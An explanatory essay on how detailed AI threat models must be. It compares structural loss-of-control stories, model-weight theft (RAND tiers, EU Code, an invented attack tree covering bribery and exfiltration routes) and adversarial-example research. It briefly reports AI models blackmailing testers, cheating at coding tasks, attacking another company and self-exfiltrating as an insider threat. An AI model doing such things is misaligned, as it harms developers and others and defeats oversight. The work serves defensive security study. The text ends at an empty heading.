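# How specific a threat model must be to guide AI safety work

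## What a threat model specifies and why slow-failure stories are called vague

A threat model describes what can go wrong in a system in enough detail that someone can choose defences and check them. The term comes from computer security. AI safety researchers now also use it for an argument about how people might lose control of advanced AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several such arguments, including some about AI systems that seek power. In other accounts, institutions gradually hand decisions to AI, for understandable reasons, until people can no longer steer the result, with no power-seeking AI or other villain involved. Critics call these slow-failure stories too vague to act on. Whether the critics are right depends on what a description must contain to be usable.

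Two descriptions of threats show how much the level of detail can vary. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024), as chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for American health care. On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. They then moved into other systems and copied data. Nine days after logging in, they launched ransomware, which encrypted Change's systems so that the company could not use them. The second description is a single sentence: society gradually loses control to AI systems that optimise proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure.

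A defender who reads the first description knows to put a second factor on the portal, look for other portals without one, and limit how far a single login can reach. Each job has an owner, and someone can check whether the owner did it. The description was also useful outside the company. Senator Ron Wyden said his committee was drafting legislation in response and called for security standards across the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. A report carried by ArcaMax adds that UnitedHealth already required multi-factor authentication company-wide, so the problem was to find out why nobody had enforced the rule.

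The sentence about proxies supports none of this, because it doesn't specify whose AI systems are meant, which decisions they make or what anyone would have to change. Even a reader who fully believes it can't tell from it what to do.

The comparison is a little unfair, since Witty was describing a past break-in and nobody can give the date of a future one. But even without the dates and the gang's name, his description still works as a forecast that someone with a stolen password will get in through a portal that lacks a second factor.

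### The four questions and their vocabulary

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the practice around four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of each question in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

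He asks what a team is "working on" rather than what it is "building", because "building" tends to lead people to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose so that people without security training can answer it. When asked what to do about a risk, a team can answer that it will reduce it, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. It may also stop collecting photographs of identity cards because protecting them costs more than they are worth. The last question began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we fix them?) and grew to cover longer-term evidence, such as whether outside testers find fewer serious flaws than before.

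Much of the trouble with slow-failure stories starts when people ask what to do about them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack helped write, lists "Admiration for the Problem" among the habits that undermine threat modeling, meaning that people analyse a danger without ever reaching a remedy. Shostack says this can happen when practitioners who fear missing the big picture analyse larger and larger systems. They have less influence over these systems, so they can act on a smaller share of the analysis. He had software in mind, but accounts of society losing control are especially prone to this problem because society is about as large a system as anyone could choose.

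In a threat model, an asset is something of value that could be lost, such as patient records, human say over a decision, or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces and that make it work). A threat actor is a person, group or AI system that causes harm on purpose. A pathway is the sequence of steps from the present to the harm. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent one of those steps.

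The standard definitions, which come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), don't strictly require a threat to involve an attacker. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat alongside hostile attack. In its example, a server might go offline because of a flood of malicious traffic, a disloyal or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut. Still, the word "threat" suggests an enemy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates "risk modeling" from "threat modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. NIST's wider definition can cover slow failures, provided that the threat model specifies something else in place of the attacker.

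### Harm without an attacker

Writers on AI policy used to sort most risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories concern the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those surroundings in turn shape the technology.

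The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ in whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. A risk of misuse or accident drops if one criminal's motives change or one engineer takes more care, while a structural risk stays roughly the same after any single agent changes course. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They also cite the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much this contributed to the war, but in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

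So a structural risk may have no attacker because each party is doing something defensible, and the harm comes from how their choices combine. An account of this kind is a structural narrative: the harm arises from incentives and interactions among many parties, none of whom need intend it. (NIST's "structural failures" are a different thing, namely breakdowns in equipment, software and the like.)

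Some structural stories are vague, but a structural explanation can name the people and decisions involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The pressure on the engineers was structural, but the company, the decision and the disabled safeguard are all on record.

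The boundaries of structural risk are still unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a lens, because almost any risk has some structural causes and the Uber crash was also partly an accident. The post includes Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", the best-known slow-failure story, among risks with structural causes.

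### Three different complaints

People who call slow-failure stories vague may mean that no observation could show them false, that nobody could distinguish the failures they describe from ordinary social problems, or that no action follows from them. A story can have one of these problems without the others.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the complaint about falsifiability, and it targets a story of sudden catastrophe. It attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI built with present methods will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer, ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, rather than demanding evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. They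 find nothing testable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmail people in tests or cheat at coding tasks as signs of alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human. Both sides can claim the same episodes because nobody has settled in advance which observations would count against the theory. The theory may still be true even if it cannot be tested.

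One part of that book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, so even a detailed story can draw this complaint. A story becomes testable when its author predicts some sign that would be absent if the story were wrong.

Slow-failure stories are more open to the complaint that they describe ordinary social problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of possible structural harms includes monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy, all of which societies had before AI. Chin's sketch of gradual loss of control has the same problem. It runs from AI with general capabilities, through the displacement of human labour, to people who cannot afford to live and have lost their autonomy. Most of this describes technological unemployment. Chin's historical parallel is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour after automated trading amplified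 a large sell order. The crash shows that a slowly adopted technology can fail fast, but it is weaker evidence for a lasting loss of control because the market recovered.

AI may differ from earlier disruptions in whether society can recover. Ordinary social problems provoke opposition: people strike, sue, vote and regulate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that two leading accounts of gradual catastrophe, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's and the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper, are implausible because they contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful resistance. He concedes that his own list of social mechanisms, which runs from political mobilisation to emotional attachment to machines, is not yet a systematic way of building scenarios. His criticism still shows authors what to add. If they think AI is different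 because the usual corrections stop working, they have to explain which corrections stop and why.

The clearest evidence on the complaint about action is a decision to leave structural risks out of a safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. For misuse, they ask what a threat actor would do with a given capability, build tests for that capability, and set thresholds at which safeguards come in. They place structural risks outside the paper's scope, although Dafoe is a co-author, because such risks often each need their own approach and many call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. This is a judgement about who can act, and it would hold even if the slow-failure stories were much more detailed. To people inside a laboratory,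 a problem that others must solve looks the same as one with no remedy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the further possibility that people could deal with such problems as they appear, in which case the story might call for action later rather than now.

Three cases show that a threat model can draw one of these complaints without the others. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario may be untestable, but the death of everyone is clearly not an ordinary social problem, and it is plain from their title what they want people not to do. The Uber crash is easy to investigate and act on, but hard to distinguish from any other case of a company cutting corners. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss AI that helps one state track another's missile submarines, which would push both towards striking early in a crisis. Researchers can study whether tracking is improving, and the danger is hardly an everyday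 one, but no single government has an obvious move because no authority stands above states to enforce a bargain.

### Seven questions for any account

We can judge how specific an account is by checking how many of seven fields it fills in, and three of the terms used in those fields need defining. A deployer is the organisation that uses an automated system to make real decisions, and it takes the attacker's place in the threat model when there is no attacker. A decision domain is the bounded set of decisions handed to the system, such as debt recovery or credit approval. A failed correction is a process, such as a court, audit, market or election, that should have detected and reversed the harm but did not, together with the reason it failed.

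| Field | Question | Stolen password | "Society gradually loses control…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer or threat actor | Who runs the system, or attacks it? | A ransomware gang | Not given |
| Decision domain | Which decisions are at stake? | Who may log in remotely | Not given |
| Asset | What could be lost? | Patient data, working payment systems | "Control", over what is unclear |
| Pathway | By what steps? | Login, spread, copying, encryption | "Gradually" |
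| Failed safeguard or correction | What should have stopped it, and why didn't it? | Multi-factor authentication, required but missing | Not given |
| Observable sign | What would look different if it were under way? | Portals with no second factor, traces of intrusion | Not given |
| Intervention point | Which step could an identifiable party change? | The login, by the portal's owner | Not given |

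Specifying an observable sign answers the complaint about falsifiability, and specifying an intervention point answers the one about action. Distinguishing a slow failure from ordinary trouble requires both the decision domain and the failed correction. The failed correction matters more here than in computer security. Change Healthcare had nine days between the break-in and the ransomware, whereas a failure that unfolds over years gives auditors, judges and voters many chances to notice. An author has to explain why they all missed it or why noticing did not help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extinction pathways, similarly requires arguments for extinction to show why intervention and adaptation would fail.

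Filling in the last field is not enough either. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, as the same analysis points out, but other routes may stay open. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when attackers respond to a safeguard by changing their target, method or timing. With structural pathways, a similar shift can happen without anyone planning it, for instance when one firm holds back and a competitor takes its customers.

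### Concrete, precise and probable

People who ask for a "more specific" story conflate three properties. A story is concrete if it refers to identifiable parties and decisions, precise if its claims are exact, and probable if it is likely to come true.

Witty told Congress that his company repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, more than 450,000 a year. The figure is precise, but it identifies no attacker or target, so a defender can do little with it. By contrast, the explanation of the Uber crash identifies particular engineers and a particular switch, but does not measure how far career pressure raised the risk. In AI safety, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises a four-premise argument by Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. A date and numbered premises make an argument easier to examine, but they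 do not identify which organisation will hand over which decision.

Probability often falls as the other two rise. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so a detailed story can never be more probable than the bare claim it illustrates. Suppose a pathway has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it. The whole pathway then has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. "Society gradually loses control" covers that pathway and every other one leading to the same end, so it is at least as likely as any of them. Because it leaves the steps open, it is a safe prediction but useless as a guide. In Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control, by contrast, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. This pathway comes from a work of fiction, and Chin allows that some readers will find it unrealistic, but they can argue about its particular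 steps.

There is also no standard way to estimate the likelihood of a slow failure. NIST's guide bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. It bases the likelihood of any other event on historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. Both estimates cover a stated period. An account with no adversary therefore has to rely on evidence from the past. There is little such evidence for gradual loss of control to AI, and the most useful comes from cases in which a known organisation automated a known set of decisions.

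## Theft of model weights: a threat with a named attacker

The theft of a model's weights gives security engineers more to work with than most AI risks do. The weights are a file with an owner, and a thief has to copy that file. Engineers can therefore use the methods they already apply to databases and payment systems.

Model weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Once the copy runs on the thief's own machines, the developer can't monitor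 it, restrict it or get it back.

RAND's researchers also chose the weights because a developer can realistically defend them. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model are easier to protect because they fill terabytes and few people need to read them in full. The researchers left out models with published weights, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

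### Mapping the system

Engineers usually begin a threat model by drawing the system. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) suggests gathering the system's architects, a tester and a security specialist around a whiteboard. He starts from the system rather than the attackers, who are harder to list. For model weights, the drawing would have boxes for the training cluster, the storage, the researchers' machines and the servers that handle customer requests, with arrows for the data flowing between them.

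Dotted lines on the drawing mark trust boundaries, which enclose whatever one party directly controls. One line separates the company from its customers, who send in text and get text back but should never have access to the weights. Another separates the weight storage from the office network. Wherever an arrow crosses a line, the team asks what could go wrong. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises, which puts a copy of the weights outside the developer's boundary.

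Teams check the drawing against a list called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six types of threat, so that they don't have to rely on inspiration. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, such as an engineer with rights to the storage. Tampering means altering the weights or the data that produced them. Repudiation means being able to deny having done something, for instance because nobody logged the copying. Information disclosure is the theft itself. Denial of service means making the model unavailable, and elevation of privilege means turning an ordinary account into one that can read the weights.

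Each type has familiar remedies, such as multi-factor authentication against spoofing and encryption against disclosure. In the organisations Shostack works with, 80 to 90 per cent of the issues found through threat modelling are reasonably easy to fix.

An attack tree shows how one weakness leads to another, which the list produced by STRIDE does not. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. At some points any one branch is enough, so the attacker picks the one that needs the fewest resources, while at others the attacker has to complete every step, so the resources needed add up. With estimates for the individual steps, a defender can work out which route to the goal needs the fewest resources.

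### An attacker with a budget

A company can't tell from either tool when to stop adding defences. A determined government could get past almost any defence, so engineers need to know which attackers the company means to resist. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a minimum. It defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. Such a group spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

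Each part of this definition settles a design question. Ten professionals will probably find software flaws that nobody has reported. The experts RAND consulted rated the feasibility of finding and exploiting such a flaw on a five-point scale, giving a group of this size a 4 and a single capable hacker a 2. Installing updates promptly is therefore not enough, and the company needs a second layer of defence.

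The time limit determines how quickly the company has to notice an intruder. One measure in the Code is to check at least every six months which people and programs may use the weights. An attack lasting several months could begin and end between two checks, so the company also needs alerts that work continuously.

The group's existing infrastructure affects how to count its costs, because an exploit that would cost $500,000 to develop costs very little to reuse. RAND makes this point mainly about state hackers. Since the group starts without access, its first break-in is worth defending against. Employees already have access, so they need separate treatment.

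The budget decides which routes to block. The attack tree below is invented, with costs in thousands of euros.

| Route to a copy of the weights | Steps and costs | Total | Time | Open to this attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through software | Enter 80, reach storage 250, copy out 150 | 480 | 5 months | Yes |
| Recruit an employee | Recruit 300, copy out 150 | 450 | 4 months | Yes |
| Go through a supplier | Enter supplier 400, reach storage 250, copy out 150 | 800 | 6 months | Yes |
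| Get an accomplice hired | Place accomplice 400, copy out 150 | 550 | 2 years | No, too slow |
| Defeat the hardware's physical protection | Single step 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 year | No, too slow and expensive |
| Order the company to hand over a copy | Needs a state's legal powers | n/a | n/a | No |

The costs are made up, but the pattern is realistic. For a group of this size, RAND's experts rated bribery at 4, and rated both placing a job candidate and penetrating hardware at 1.

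The attacker's cheapest route is to recruit an employee, which costs €450,000. Suppose the company requires two employees to approve any access, so that the attacker has to recruit both. That route now costs €750,000, but the attacker can break in through software for €480,000 instead. The new rule therefore adds only €30,000 to the cost of a theft.

All three open routes end with copying the file out. If the company raises the cost of that step from €150,000 to €750,000, the totals rise to €1.08 million, €1.05 million and €1.4 million, and every route is over budget. One way to raise the cost is to limit outgoing data. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the storage can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying everything would take 200 days, which is longer than most people mean by "several months".

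These margins are small, and AI is shrinking them. If AI tools halved the cost of entering the network and reaching the storage, breaking in through software would cost €915,000, which is again within the €1 million budget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. €1 million probably buys a more capable attack now than when the drafters chose the figure. Their phrase "roughly comparable" could still cover a smaller group with good AI tools.

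### The Security Goal and RAND's five tiers

Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its defences are meant to stop. These must include at least the ten-person group and insiders, plus any other attackers the company expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The company therefore has some discretion over whether to plan for a hostile state.

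Signatories then adopt a list of protections, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The list includes a register of every device that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, and background checks on staff. Each signatory has to explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the goal. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

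Together, these rules fill all seven fields of a usable account. The threat actor is the ten-person group, the asset is the weights, the decision domain is who may read or copy them, and the pathways are routes like those in the tree. For the other three fields, an auditor can look for missing safeguards, the alerts provide an observable sign, and the developer can change the steps that matter.

The drafters seem to have taken their attacker from RAND's report, which has five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL). RAND's third tier is almost identical to the drafters' attacker, except that its budget is in dollars and it includes insiders.

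| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
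| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

To connect attackers to defences, the researchers identified 38 ways of getting at the weights and asked experts to score how feasible each would be for each tier of attacker. They first put each defence into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it defends against. Placing a job candidate scores 1 for the first three tiers and 3 for the fourth, so defences against it would start at SL4. They then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave.

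The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about states, whose methods often stay secret for years. Each score also describes a single attempt. If an attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and twenty groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

### How secure the laboratories are

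*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 online essay, judged that the leading AI companies were broadly at SL3. That would be roughly enough to stop the ten-person group but not a state. The essay adds that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure and was limiting outgoing data through its network, though SL4 calls for limits built into hardware.

Others doubt that companies have reached even SL3. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, companies either do not claim to be secure against hacker groups or make dubious claims.

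Anthropic's recent security lapses look like mistakes rather than the work of an elite team. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three from March and April 2026: a misconfigured system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, someone mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, and a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. None of these involved the theft of weights, but an attacker who can exploit mistakes like these does not need a sophisticated attack.

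Work on stronger defences has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants from laboratories, government, data centres and chip suppliers drafting a standard for SL5.

### Does threat modelling find real flaws?

Security engineers use these methods widely, but the evidence for them is limited. In most experiments, teams analyse a system and researchers score each team's list of threats. Precision is the share of judged threats that are correct, recall is the share of known threats that the team found, and productivity is the number of correct threats found per hour.

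*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared a team using STRIDE with a team using a variant called eSTRIDE. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team listed 13. The researchers couldn't judge 15 of the STRIDE team's threats because the descriptions lacked detail. They found the other 12 correct, along with all 13 of the eSTRIDE team's. The STRIDE team's precision was 100 per cent only because the calculation left out the 15 vague entries. Counting them as failures would lower it to 44 per cent. So even professionals with a bounded system and a checklist can produce threat descriptions too vague to assess.

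Researchers have found little reason to prefer one threat-modeling technique over another. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier comparison because past results were inconclusive and gave practitioners little guidance. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews this literature and reports no significant difference in productivity or precision between analyzing a system part by part and interaction by interaction. In another experiment, participants found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (written scenarios of abuse), but not significantly more.

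Practitioners agree that threat analysis makes products more secure, but that is an opinion, and in the experiments researchers scored lists of threats rather than counting break-ins. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a case study of an organisation that adopted threat modelling for the first time, which comes closer to the practical question but covers only one organisation.

### Where the method runs out

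A precise description of an attacker can direct attention to the wrong one. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The Code does cover AI models as attackers, since its definition of insider threats includes a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems. But that definition was written with threats to the developer's own assets in mind, and here the victim was another company.

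A threat model can also name the wrong asset. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so it doesn't need to steal the weights. RAND had included this route in 2024, but its experts rated it only 2 out of 5 even for major state institutions, and they agreed that their estimates for AI-specific attacks were very uncertain.

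The method is harder to apply when the asset has no clear boundary. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's five tiers to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These exist in code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The list of attack routes grows from 38 to 44, and they warn that it is still not exhaustive. Their main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the highest tiers this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, which would change how researchers work. Even so, a company can decide who works on what, an authority that nobody has over a whole economy.

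A capable owner may still fail to act. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that AI companies have strong incentives to do little beyond the status quo and that stricter security burdens staff. A company can use an attack tree to decide where to spend money, but the tree doesn't explain why the company hasn't spent it. As with the Uber crash, the reasons may lie in competition and incentives.

STRIDE also misses harm that nobody intends. The Code includes accidental leaks under insider threats but, like Chin, uses the term "risk modelling" for the wider dangers of AI. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. Nobody impersonates a user, alters the data or reads anything they shouldn't, the logs are complete, and the service never goes down. The system could still turn away thousands of people who would have repaid, and a STRIDE review would find nothing wrong.

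## Adversarial examples: a precise problem without a realistic attacker

In the 2010s, machine learning researchers gave adversarial attacks a precise mathematical definition and wrote dozens of papers on stopping them. Unlike the engineers who guard model weights, these researchers rarely described anyone who would want to carry out such an attack.

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a machine learning model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write that the interest in small changes began with a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's team slightly altered the pixels of images that a leading classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then gave them different labels. People usually couldn't tell the altered images from the originals.

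### The formal problem

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of each pixel. Call the correct label y and the classifier f. The attacker adds a list of changes, δ, and looks for the changes that make the classifier do worst:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. The size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, is measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. A common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

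An invented example shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier reads a greyscale image of 2,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. One photograph of a cat scores 0.3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255, or about 0.031, and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together the 2,000 changes lower it by 0.63, to −0.33, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.014.

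Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the network can calculate which way to nudge each pixel, make a small change in that direction, and repeat. This usually finds a damaging change, though not always the worst one. Researchers then score a defence by how often the classifier still gives the right label under attack.

### Looking for the attacker

The criticism came from inside the field, as one of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to introduce this way of scoring classifiers. The team surveyed papers that proposed defences against small changes and found that well over fifty used the same "standard rules". In these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε, and tries to cause an error. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service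 that someone would attack under those rules.

They found plenty of attackers, with different constraints:

| Attacker | Goal | What the attacker has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate streamer | Get a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | A picture that viewers can enjoy |
| Spammer | Get an advertisement past an email filter | The advertisement |
| Malware author | Get a program past a virus detector | The program's harmful function |
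| Person banned from a site | Get past face-matching cameras and guards | The look of an ordinary, uncovered face |
| Phone thief | Unlock a phone that recognises its owner's face | Nothing |

None of these attackers needs to make a change that people can't see. The streamer's customers will put up with a cropped picture, and the spammer can compose a new image from scratch instead of retouching one chosen at random. A subtle change can still help, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who can't manage that can change the image obviously instead.

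In the most common motivating story, an attacker alters a stop sign so slightly that drivers notice nothing, but a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make the car safe when a sign is missing.

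Experiments on real vehicles have not removed this objection. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but much less often than expected overall. These experiments show that the attack is possible, but an attacker would still need a reason to prefer it to the bag. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

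Unlike the €1 million in the EU's Code of Practice, the limit ε is unrelated to an attacker's budget. It rules out the bag, which costs almost nothing, but permits a pixel-by-pixel calculation that takes expertise. It also isn't a good measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it counts as a large change in any of these norms.

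A defence built for the wrong attacker can also make a system easier to attack. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the classifier's errors on ordinary images. An attacker who submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake would therefore succeed more often against the defended system than against the original.

Later evidence from practice mostly supports the view that the problem lacks a realistic attacker. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In one month the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, and saw blurred logos, cropped images and missing company names. They could not rule out that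 someone had used an optimisation method. Their sample would also miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have classified that page with confidence.

### Making claims refutable

Even within the standard rules, researchers had trouble telling which defences worked. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later proved weaker than first reported. Carlini and colleagues propose that every defence come with a threat model stating the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so that an experiment could disprove claims about it.

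The attacker's goal might be to cause any error or one particular error. A malware author wants the detector to pass a harmful program as harmless, and gains nothing from the reverse. The attacker's capabilities might be restricted by a limit such as ε or, for malware, by the requirement that the altered program still works. Defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

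If someone claims only that a classifier is "robust", a critic doesn't know what would refute the claim. A more precise claim is that the classifier stays 60 per cent accurate against an attacker who knows everything about it and changes each input by at most 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. A critic can refute this by getting accuracy down to 40 per cent within that limit. Showing that larger changes reduce accuracy may be useful, but it doesn't refute the claim.

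Carlini and colleagues add a checklist for avoiding common mistakes. Researchers should design new attacks against the particular defence, since old attacks may fail for incidental reasons, and should report accuracy without an attack. They should also check that attacks succeed more often as ε grows and that, with large enough changes, the classifier does no better than guessing. If it still does well, the attack is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

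Most of the checklist works just as well with an imaginary attacker. The main exception is that a defence justified on security grounds should have a threat model that realistically represents some adversary. A claim can therefore be fully refutable, which addresses one of the complaints about slow-failure stories, without identifying whom to guard against.

### The case for an imaginary attacker

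Carlini and colleagues defend work that has no real attacker in view, partly because simulated attacks can test for rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but a determined search might find it. If even a powerful search finds nothing, engineers have good evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

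Catherine Olsson (writing as catherio, 2019) called adversarial examples a proof of concept in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. They show that a system whose safety depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake is unsafe, whether or not anyone ever tampers with a stop sign.

Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors had meant the abstract version as a toy problem that would be easy to score. The boldest hope was that its solutions would carry over to realistic problems, but by 2018 this was not happening. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its chosen limit, but it failed every time they altered only the background around each digit. They typically needed six attempts to cause an error by drawing a random line across the image.

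Carlini and colleagues claim more modestly that if small changes can fool a classifier, realistic attackers almost certainly can too, so robustness to small changes is a necessary first step. This is plausible for a classifier on its own, but less so for a whole product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before it relies on a classifier of post content. A spammer who could fool that classifier would still have to get past the other checks.

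### The debate in 2025 and 2026

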